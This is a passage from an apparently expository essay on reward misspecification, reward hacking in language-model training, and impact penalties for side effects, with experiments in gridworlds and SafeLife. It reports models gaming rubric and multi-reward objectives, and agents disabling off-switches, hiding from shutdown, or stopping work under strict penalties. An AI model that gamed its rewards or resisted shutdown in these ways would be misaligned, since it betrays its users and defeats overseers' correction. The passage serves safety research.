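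Testing the proxy against human judgments cannot guarantee that designers will catch bad weights, according to a separate result in the same paper. In a world where states vary continuously, some proxy will pass the test and still lead to the worst possible state, however small the tolerance for disagreement and however rarely the proxy may exceed it. This proxy matches human values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the state people like least. Random testing would almost never sample the spike, but a strong optimizer would find it. Cross and colleagues concede that this proxy is not natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

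### When the objective rewards a means as if it were an end

An objective can also go wrong by rewarding something people want only as a step toward something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a slight error of this kind can have severe effects.

The example has three states. In the common state nothing happens, and an attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. Success takes the agent to the instrumental goal, where people lose 1 unit of reward. The agent can then move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M, before returning to the common state. The best policy always tries to move to the next state, for an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. If ε is 0.01 and M is 100, this is about 0.97.

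Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives M/20, or 5 units, at the instrumental goal. An agent that keeps moving averages about 1.03 proxy units per step, because it spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets 5 per step. An agent maximizing the proxy therefore stays there and never reaches the terminal goal again, and people lose 1 unit per step, the worst possible average in this world.

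The general theorem considers proxies that mix the true reward of a state with its *value*, the reward people can expect to follow from being in that state. For any share of value in the mixture, however small, maximizing the proxy gives the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

This mixing happens easily when a system learns its reward from human choices. Someone comparing two short clips of behaviour will tend to prefer the one that leaves the agent in a better position, even if nothing good has happened yet. The usual method treats that preference as a sign of immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if people judge single steps this way and the data are plentiful, the learned reward is the value of each state plus a constant.

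In 2018, an agent played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. To finish the level, it had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because it kept receiving reward for progress. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder get better by resisting their compulsions for longer and longer periods. A hypothetical AI therapist that earns proxy reward for each short success, and none once the patient is cured, might never move on to longer periods.

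The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real systems. They expect problems where the most rewarding states can't be visited often and where a useful but unrewarding step can be repeated freely. Both conditions seem fairly common. For example, a therapist can't keep curing a patient who is already cured, but can set the same one-minute exercise every week.

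### Scoring several attributes at once

Most reward models give each answer one overall score. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with two outputs. One predicts which of two answers people prefer, and the other scores attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They then optimized language models against this reward model, using prompts unlike those in its training data, and checked the results with a larger reward model in place of human judgment.

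Zhang and colleagues found that training the two outputs together worked better than the alternatives they tried, including an existing method that separates only length from quality. When they instead trained an overall model and an attribute model separately and averaged the scores, the pair did well in reinforcement learning but worse than an ordinary single-score reward model at picking the best of up to 405 answers. They blame the weaker attribute model, since detailed labels are scarcer than simple preferences. Naming an attribute in the objective therefore helps less when the attribute is measured poorly.

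Naming every attribute isn't always enough, even when each is measured accurately. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for answering correctly, using the required format and keeping to a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy dropped from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers. Each of these earned 2 points out of 3, and as they replaced correct answers, training had fewer correct examples to reinforce.

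Their remedy changes the weights during training, giving more weight to any reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or has stopped improving. On three sets of test problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 55.9 percent accuracy before training, 37.5 percent after training with equal weights, and 60.7 percent after training with changing weights. Its format score was 94.4 percent with equal weights and 70.2 percent with changing weights. Equal weights also gave a higher simple average of accuracy, format and length, 75.4 to 66.8, but that average is a poor guide here because a well-formatted wrong answer is worth very little.

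When answers can't be checked automatically, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for each prompt. A second language model grades the answer on every criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on medical questions, then asked three leading language models to compare its answers with those of the untrained version. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

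This run used a strong grader, so careless grading wasn't the main cause. The problem was worse with a weaker grader. The share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with the weaker grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one. These percentages are estimates, because the judges are also language models and may miss the same errors as the grader.

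### Floors, and looking after the worst-off attribute

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one attribute can make up for any loss in another. A *floor* limits the loss by requiring an attribute to stay above a level that people choose. If the platform's agent maximizes a + b, any floor on well-being between about 1.9 and 3.7 leaves people at least as well off as they started.

While circumstances stay the same, a weight can have the same effect as a floor. For example, giving well-being a weight of 0.4 leads to exactly the same state as a floor of 2. But if each level of well-being comes to need four times as much resource, the agent with the weight lets well-being drop to 0, because each unit of resource now preserves less of it. The agent with the floor still keeps it at 2.

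This protection sacrifices some utility. After the change, the agent with the floor ends at (2, 2, 2), with a utility of 6, while the agent with the weight ends at 6.64. The best feasible state is (3, 3, 1), with a utility of 7, so people would have accepted less well-being in exchange for more of the other two attributes, but the floor ruled that out. A floor suits attributes whose neglect would be much worse than some lost utility. It also has to be attainable. Even before the change, no agent could have met a floor of 5, which would use 32 units of resource.

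Under a *maximin* rule, the agent raises whichever attribute is lowest. With the original constraint, this leads to (3, 3, 3) without anyone choosing weights or floors. After the change it leads to (2, 2, 2), the same result as the floor, with the same large loss of utility. The rule also requires scores that are comparable across attributes. If the measure of well-being reads 2 points too high, the agent ends up with well-being at about 1.4 and the others at 3.4, for a utility of 8.25, lower than at the start. The same error wouldn't affect an agent maximizing a + b + c, because adding 2 to every total doesn't change which one is highest.

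Developers of language models use several versions of these rules. Safe RLHF, covered in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), scores helpfulness and safety costs separately, then uses constrained optimization to maximize helpfulness while keeping safety costs within limits. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a gate when training a model to be concise, so a short answer earns a high reward only if it is correct.

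*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares sums with rules of this kind, using the same list of criteria for both. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, then measured how many rubric criteria its answers met and how appropriate the answers were by physician-written standards not used in training. A language model graded the answers on both measures.

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Appropriateness |
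|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Advice to drink plenty of water can add as much to the sum as the correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and it is much easier to produce. The model trained on the sum wrote almost 11,000 characters in response to a prompt that mentioned only that a baby had a fever. The response failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

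Grouping criteria changes how much each one adds to the score. If a group counts only when all its criteria hold, meeting one adds, on average, the group's weight multiplied by the chance that the rest hold. In a group of three, if the other two each have an independent 50% chance of holding, meeting the third adds a quarter of the group's weight. If the other two are almost certain to hold, it adds nearly all of the weight. A *failure clause* cancels the group's credit if the answer does something specific and harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

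But grouping criteria weakens the training signal. The algorithm compares eight answers to the same prompt and learns from the differences in their scores. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the comparisons, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from them. Coverage fell to 33.5, though appropriateness stayed at 36.9. Giving partial credit within groups worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, so the benefit seems to come from judging criteria together rather than from strictness.

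Mahmoud and colleagues attribute these failures to rubrics that leave out important ways for an answer to be bad, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes them to the sum. Its experiment shows that the sum matters, because changing only the grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. But about two thirds of the loss remained, and even the best version did much worse on appropriateness than the untrained model. Credit still adds up across groups, so padding an answer still raises its score. I suspect both explanations are partly right.

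### Combining several reward models

Another precaution is to train several reward models and combine their scores, which Coste and colleagues tested against overoptimization in 2023. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine them: take the average, take the lowest score, or take the average and subtract a penalty for disagreement. Taking the lowest score applies a maximin rule to the models' scores for an answer instead of to its attributes. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains the appeal of this method, which is that the lowest score won't overrate a bad answer as long as at least one model doesn't.

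Suppose the platform has three proxies, each of which weights one attribute at 0.1 and the other two at 1. Maximizing any one of them leads to a utility of 7.22. If each underweights a different attribute, an agent that maximizes either their average or their lowest score ends at (3, 3, 3), because the errors offset one another. If all three underweight well-being, the utility is 7.22 again, and comparing the proxies doesn't reveal the error because they agree.

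Real reward models often share their errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews evidence that ensembles are more robust when their members differ from the start of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, than when they differ only in the final stage of training. Even in the more varied ensembles, all members share some failures. In earlier work with language reward models, disagreement among members was only weakly related to their error. Ensembles help most with accidental errors in one model and least with an attribute that the people supplying the judgments overlooked.

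### Attributes nobody can measure or list

Every method so far needs a score for each attribute. When people can't measure an attribute directly, they have to use a correlated proxy, such as a survey of how users feel about their community. Setting a minimum survey score would then protect the score but not necessarily the attribute itself.

Some attributes are harder to list than others. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric can list the facts and warnings an answer should contain, but hardly every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. They sorted 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, and only 8.6 percent went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers satisfied from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the other criteria satisfied fell from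 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

Naming more attributes in the objective leaves fewer at risk, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem still applies to any that are missing. Protecting an attribute nobody has thought of requires a rule that covers it without naming it.

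## What if the agent must leave everything else as it was?

The simplest rule of this sort forbids the agent to change anything its objective doesn't include. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this rule to their model, so every attribute outside the proxy must keep its starting value throughout. They show (Proposition 2) that, with a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility.

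The suitable proxy is true utility with the unmentioned attributes frozen at their starting values. Write a state as s = (j, k), where j lists the mentioned attributes and k the unmentioned ones, and let k₀ be the starting values of the latter. The proxy is Ũ(j) = U(j, k₀). The proof takes two lines:

1. If the agent leaves the unmentioned attributes alone, then k = k₀.
2. Therefore U(s) = U(j, k) = U(j, k₀) = Ũ(j).

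On the imaginary platform, this proxy is a + b + 3.585, so the agent maximizes a + b while well-being stays at 3.585. Well-being uses 12 of the 24 units of resource. The agent splits the other 12 evenly, which brings watch time and quality to 2.585 each and true utility to 8.755. That is better than the 8.585 people started with, and the result no longer depends on how far well-being could have fallen. The maximum is 9, but reaching it requires well-being to drop to 3, which the rule doesn't allow.

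How much people gain depends on which attributes the designers happened to include in the proxy. If the proxy had included watch time and well-being, quality would have stayed at 3, already its best level, and the agent would have reached a utility of 9. If it had included quality and well-being, watch time would have stayed at 2, and the utility would have been 8.64.

If the designers name only one attribute and no resources are idle, nothing can improve. For example, quality at 3 and well-being at 3.585 use 20 units between them, so watch time can't rise above its current 2. If resources are idle, the agent can use them to raise the named attribute. From (2, 2, 2), where half the resource is idle, it can raise watch time alone to 4, which increases utility from 6 to 8.

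Freezing the unmentioned attributes does not correct wrong weights on the mentioned ones. If the proxy gives quality a tenth of its proper weight, the agent ends with a utility of 7.16, well below its starting value, even though well-being does not change.

### From a ban to a penalty

In the model, the agent can read a complete list of attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is the hard part, since a real agent would have to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has written down. Researchers call such an unwanted change a *side effect*. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) connects the problem to the frame problem, a puzzle from 1969 about how to specify everything an action does not change.

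An outright ban on change is also too strict, because most useful work changes something for good. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

reward at each step = r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is a *baseline* state representing how things would otherwise be, d measures how far the new state is from the baseline, and β sets how strong the penalty is. With a sensible β, the agent breaks the eggs but walks around the vase. The KL penalty on language models also keeps a system close to where it started, but it measures the model's outputs, not their effects on the world.

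A penalty for change can be set at the wrong level. Suppose the platform's agent could measure well-being, and maximized a + b minus β for every unit by which well-being differs from 3.585.

| Penalty β | Well-being c | True utility U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 7.22 |
| 0.5 | 2.26 | 8.79 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 3.36 | 8.92 |
| 2 or more | 3.585 | 8.755 |

For decreases in well-being, the penalty has the same effect as giving well-being a weight of β in the objective, so a weak penalty leads to the same failures as in the last section. If the penalty is too strong, the loss in utility is at most 0.245 units here, because the platform starts close to its best state. The loss would be larger if the platform started in a worse state.

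### Measuring change that nobody listed

The table assumes that the agent can measure well-being. The proposals for *impact measures* try to define d without naming any particular attribute.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) describe an agent that maximizes u − μR, where u is its task, R is its impact on the world and μ sets the importance of R. They put an upper limit on u so that the agent can't justify an enormous impact with an enormous gain. They measure impact against a world in which the agent never switched on. To make this a real possibility, the start signal could pass through a wire with a tiny chance of failing.

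The designers then pick a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is the list of their values, X means that the signal got through and ¬X means that it didn't, the penalty is

R = max over v of |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|.

The agent only has to estimate how much its own activation changes the probabilities of these variables, so nobody needs to measure them or define them perfectly. The hope is that no agent could seize a lot of power without disturbing some of them, even if nobody predicted which ones.

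This formula is flawed if we take it literally, because any exact list of values for billions of variables is very unlikely. If a million outcomes are equally likely with the agent off, and a different million are equally likely with it on, R is only one in a million even though the two futures have nothing in common. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula might work, and one that adds up the differences would avoid this problem. They also suggest quite different definitions, including one in which impact is low if a later observer would need a lot of information to tell whether the agent had ever been on.

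Krakovna and colleagues look instead at what the agent can still bring about. The *reachability* of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes slow routes count for less. An obvious penalty is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But once the agent has done anything irreversible, that penalty is at its maximum, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* avoids this by averaging the loss over all states:

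d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every possible state y and |S| is the number of states.

A room with two vases, in which nothing else can change, has four states, since each vase is either whole or broken. The agent can reach all four at the start. With γ set to 1, the penalty is 0.5 after the agent breaks one vase, because it can then reach only two states, and 0.75 after it breaks both, because it can reach only one. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases.

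*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces states with goals. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which they can generate at random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could still collect if it took action a now and pursued goal i from then on. The agent compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

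reward = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

In this formula, R is again the task reward. If doing nothing leaves two auxiliary goals worth 10 and 20, and an action would change them to 4 and 23, the changes add up to 9 and the penalty is λ × 9/30, or 0.3λ. Both the loss of 6 and the gain of 3 add to the penalty. Turner and colleagues include gains because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from hiding from operators who want to shut it down. An agent that hides can achieve more of every goal than one that lets them shut it down.

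Random goals can protect things people care about, the argument goes, because goals tend to share requirements. For example, broken equipment interferes with nearly every task people might want a factory to do, including the one the designers failed to specify. Turner and colleagues imagine the designers correcting the objective over several rounds, and want the agent to still be able to pursue the right objective when it receives it. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formalizes this idea with instructions that arrive after a delay.

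Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the same thought, that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else afterwards. Their agent gets a bonus for every possible future task that it could still complete. If task i is to reach a goal state that lies n steps away, its value is γⁿ, and the bonus is

β · D · Σ F(i) · γⁿ,

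where F(i) is the probability of task i, and D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. They treat every state as an equally likely future goal.

This bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere. If a person is about to eat the food in the room, any future task that involves the food will soon be impossible, so the agent can protect its bonus by taking the food away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. If the reference agent would need n′ steps to complete a task, the value of the task becomes γ raised to the larger of n and n′. Tasks that would have become impossible anyway are then worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to save them. They show that, in worlds without chance, the modified bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

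### Compared with what?

Each of these measures needs a baseline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no outside events, so the starting state is also the state that inaction would have produced. When outside events change the world, the two states differ.

| Baseline | What the agent compares with | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It blocks changes that others cause |
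| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It may undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | It may ignore delayed harm |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first fault with a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a customer who will eat it. Eating it would be an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

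An agent that compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing leaves the customer alone, since the dish would have gone anyway. But suppose its task is to rescue a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent can avoid further penalties by collecting its reward for the rescue and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*.

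The stepwise baseline penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it. After the rescue, the intact vase is part of the new baseline, so the agent has no incentive to undo the rescue. But if the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step and will break whether or not the agent acts, so the break goes unpenalized. To account for delayed effects like this, the agent has to simulate what happens after its action and compare it with what happens if it does nothing.

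Even that misses some harm, as Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020. Suppose an agent has to go to a shop, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will eventually knock over a vase. With the simulation, the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, which it must do to leave. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. With a baseline taken from the beginning, when the vase was safe, it would close the door.

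For this reason the 2020 paper recommends comparing with inaction from the start, whereas the 2018 paper and Turner and colleagues preferred the stepwise comparison. Offsetting was the original reason for abandoning the comparison with inaction from the start, but the 2020 paper's main experiments don't test for it, and neither baseline looks safe in general.

Doing nothing is also hard to define. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that a driver who judges each moment against inaction might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive option. Krakovna and colleagues note that inaction on a winding road always leads to a crash, so an agent judged against that baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. "Follow the road" would be a better baseline, but somebody has to think of it, and it applies only to driving.

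Suppose an outside event lowers well-being on the imaginary platform to 1. An agent that must preserve the starting state has to restore well-being to 3.585, and people end up with 8.755. An agent that must preserve what would have happened without it leaves well-being at 1, and people end up with 7.92. But if the event lowers well-being only to 3, restoring it wastes 4 units of resource, and the second agent, which leaves it at 3, reaches the best possible state.

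### The gridworld experiments

The first tests of these measures used *gridworlds*, tiny games in which an agent moves from square to square. Each game contains one side effect that counts toward a hidden score but not toward the agent's reward.

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent with each combination of baseline and deviation measure, for 10,000 episodes and 20 repetitions. They scaled the hidden score so that 1 was the best behaviour and 0 the behaviour they wanted to avoid. In the sushi game, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Adding a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty with the starting state as baseline lowered the score to 0, because the agent took the sushi. In the rescue game, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, and adding a discounted relative reachability penalty with the inaction baseline lowered it to 0.

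A third game tested whether the penalties prevented an irreversible side effect. A box blocked the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushed it permanently into a corner. An agent with no penalty took this route and scored 0. So did an agent penalized for being unable to return to the baseline, because moving the box in either direction made returning impossible. Agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline. These results somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers chose β for each game using the hidden score, which a designer who had forgotten about the box would not have.

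Turner and colleagues tested their method on five games, using 30 random auxiliary goals and removing one design choice at a time.

| Agent | Keep crate out of corner | Avoid bumping person | Leave off-switch alone | Don't undo rescue | Don't stop a moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
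| Starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalty on losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Five random goals were enough in the crate game, which supports the idea that goals share their requirements. The full version had a perfect model of the game and could look nine steps ahead. A version that had to learn everything by trial and error still disabled the off-switch. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains, so the table is stronger evidence about those two choices than about which measure is better.

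The future-task method with the reference agent caused no side effects and no interference in similar games that were small enough for the computer to calculate the bonus exactly. The largest game, with three boxes, exhausted the computer's memory, so the researchers trained a small neural network to estimate the bonus. In that game, the approximate method cut the average number of side effects from 3 per episode to 1.04. In the sushi game, the approximate agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it.

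### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test whether a method copes with a world full of things to break, which gridworlds with one vase can't show. Its grid follows the rules of John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points by building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Green patterns are scattered around the grid, many of them so fragile that one careless step destroys them, but the reward doesn't depend on them.

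To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let the world keep running after the agent has finished, run a second copy in which the agent never acted, and measure how much the green cells differ between the two. They sample 1,000 states from each run so that random fluctuation isn't counted as damage. Agents trained only for points became good at the game but kept causing side effects. These fell by 30 to 50 percent early in training, as the agents stopped wandering about, then levelled off while the agents kept getting better at their task.

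Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It helped a little on boards where nothing moved by itself. On boards with *spawners*, which keep producing new cells at random, the agent preferred to destroy the spawners so that the board would stay as it was, which is a larger-scale version of the sushi problem.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They let an agent move at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The goal had no connection with green cells. The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

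| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, nothing else moving | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |
| Remove patterns, nothing else moving | About the same | About 75% |

Surprisingly, the penalty sometimes raised the reward. A penalty can't raise the reward of an agent that already plays perfectly, but these agents were still learning, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide them toward useful behaviour. On two of the three boards without spawners, agents trained with the plain starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than those trained with attainable utility, but earned less reward. On boards with spawners, they usually earned none.

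I read these numbers as evidence that the method reduces damage but does not prevent it. Even on the boards they had trained on, the agents still destroyed many green patterns in the final test. More auxiliary goals had meant fewer side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight goals did worse than one, and this remains unexplained. None of these experiments involved a language model, and an agent that edits files or sends messages has far more ways to affect things than an agent on a grid.

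### Can "everything else" have a neutral description?

Someone has to choose what an impact measure counts, even though the measure is supposed to protect attributes that nobody thought of. Suppose a description of a room records only whether a vase is whole or broken. Breaking the vase makes one of the two states unreachable, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5. If the description also records nine places where the whole vase could stand, and treats all broken vases as one state, breaking it makes nine of the ten states unreachable and the penalty rises to 0.9, although the vase is no more valuable.

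Krakovna and colleagues accept that people care about some states much more than others, and suggest learning weights for the states from human feedback. That would help, but it brings back the problem of specifying what matters. Armstrong and Levinstein argue instead that if designers list billions of varied variables, an agent would find it very hard to do something drastic without disturbing any of them, however the list was chosen. This seems plausible for an agent that takes over the world's resources. It is less reassuring for a recommender that makes its users slightly lonelier, because that would hardly affect variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

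Turner and colleagues have the best experimental reply, since their random goals led the agent to protect green cells that nobody had told it about. But the choice of description still mattered in their experiments. When they built the auxiliary goal from a random summary of the screen instead of the trained network, it still cut side effects by 48 percent on the boards with spawners but did little on the others. Three years later, Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the proposals in *Low-impact agency* and still called a formal definition of low impact elusive.

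The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that every action alters the position of countless particles, most of which nobody cares about, while an agent's choice of breakfast for one undecided voter could swing a close election. They would not count the election as an impact if the agent couldn't have predicted it, because each result would be about as likely with or without the breakfast. Measures based on options can distinguish between changes of the same size. Pushing a box one square into a corner moves it no farther than pushing it one square along a wall, but only the push into the corner makes the box impossible to retrieve.

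Small impacts can also add up. A hundred agents might each lower well-being by an amount too small to notice. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each agent indifferent to whether the others exist, but they say this patches one problem without ruling out others.

### What if things were already bad?

Suppose an earlier agent has already pushed the platform to the state where well-being is 0 and utility is 7.05. The designers replace it with an agent that must leave well-being unchanged. Watch time and quality already share the remaining resource evenly, so the new agent changes nothing. Utility stays at 7.05 when it could have been 9, because the rule keeps well-being at its current level whether that level is good or bad.

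Krakovna and colleagues reply that a baseline is only meant to separate what the agent causes from what would have happened anyway, not to be good, so a bad default outcome is not the agent's side effect. That is a fair answer about blame, but it doesn't help the users. They can add well-being to the objective if they know it is too low, but if they don't know, preservation gives them no reason to find out.

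Others defend the starting state itself. Turner and colleagues mention a method by Shah and colleagues (2019) that treats that state as evidence of what people want. If a vase is still intact in a room full of people, they have presumably been taking care not to break it. This reasoning resembles Neth's argument that the world is already fairly well-rounded, and it has the same limits.

### How strict can the penalty be?

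Armstrong and Levinstein don't think it is safe to start with a μ so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. The designers might lower μ a million times without effect, and the next step might take the agent past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour. For some tasks there may be no safe setting. If people notice that a powerful AI has done anything, the news alone could affect economic policy and the future of AI, so the agent must either do nothing or have a large impact.

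The experiments confirm that strict penalties lead to inaction. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task. Reaching the goal ends the game, which reduces the value of every auxiliary goal to zero. The penalty divided by the scale is then exactly 1, so an agent that reaches a goal worth 1 point receives 1 − λ in total, which is negative when λ is above 1. In SafeLife, agents stopped moving once the penalty was high enough.

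Turner and colleagues are more optimistic than Armstrong and Levinstein about lowering the penalty step by step, since their agents became useful before they became destructive. But those agents acted in gridworlds, where they couldn't do much harm, so this is weak evidence about where the dangerous range begins for a powerful system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is working and allows any scoring functions in place of the auxiliary goals. It uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that tighten or loosen a threshold according to past errors, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee covers only the outcomes that the chosen definition of "undesirable" includes.

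The other solution is to exempt the impact people want. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an agent that recommends one of a thousand stocks. If it fails to switch on, a random choice replaces its recommendation. A year later, its owners announce whether the stock did best. The designers require the world with the agent to look like the world without it, given an announcement that the stock did best. A random choice would pick that stock one time in a thousand, so the agent may make its owners rich, but it must not do anything that a lucky guess wouldn't have done. In another example, two agents each supply one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Each assumes that the other is switched off, so it expects the laser to miss whatever answer it gives. Together, their answers deflect the asteroid and save the Earth. This method fails if the agents can move around and see each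 other.

These exemptions work only if people can describe the result in advance. The penalty also does not cover the advice itself, which Armstrong and Levinstein warn could still be dangerous.

### Keeping options is weaker than keeping things as they are

Proposition 2 requires the unmentioned attributes themselves to stay the same, whereas relative reachability, attainable utility and future tasks protect what the agent could still do later. This difference is large on the imaginary platform, where resources can move back to well-being as easily as they moved away. An agent that has lowered well-being to 0 can still reach every state it could reach at the start, so with γ at 1 its relative reachability penalty is zero, and people end up with 7.05.

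Discounting adds a small penalty, because going back takes time. Turner and colleagues prove a limit on this penalty for attainable utility. If the agent can travel between two states in at most k steps in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then no goal's value can differ between the states by more than (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, the limit is about 4.9, while the maximum value of any goal is 100. They consider this leniency an advantage, because it lets the agent move a crate out of the way and put it back later.

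The measures also count only the agent's abilities, not those of the people affected. Turner and colleagues note that an agent may have distant effects that its own auxiliary values don't reflect. Harm to a community that could recover only through its members' own efforts might change the score very little.

If unhappy users leave for good, the loss is irreversible and these measures can detect it. If the loss is reversible, people have to notice that well-being has fallen and tell the agent to restore it.

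## What can repeated human correction achieve in theory?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add correction to their model by letting people intervene at intervals of length δ. Each time, people see everything that has happened to the world so far. They can then keep the current proxy, send a new one, or send an OFF signal.

If people send OFF, the world stops changing. If they keep the proxy, the agent continues on the path it was following. If they send a new proxy, the agent starts raising the new score from the current state of the world. The agent always obeys. If people never change the proxy, the result is the same as in the original model, including all the harm.

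Overoptimization is no longer inevitable, because people can switch the agent off before it does damage. But the agent can't help once it is off, so we need to know how much it can improve things before people have to stop it.

### An agent that wastes resources

Without further assumptions, the best gain people can guarantee is zero, which they get by sending OFF immediately (Proposition 3).

The proof describes an agent that raises a named attribute at a small rate ε while lowering an unmentioned one at a large rate 1/ε. On the imaginary platform, an agent told to maximize a + b might raise watch time from 2 to 2.01 and lower well-being to −10 before the first human correction. The proxy rises, but true utility falls from 8.585 to −4.99. More frequent corrections don't help, because for any time δ between them, some ε is small enough to make the first interval harmful.

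Limiting the agent's speed would reduce the damage, but people would still do best to switch the agent off immediately. If well-being falls by 0.1 a day and watch time rises by 0.001 a day, they lose utility every day.

### The efficient agent

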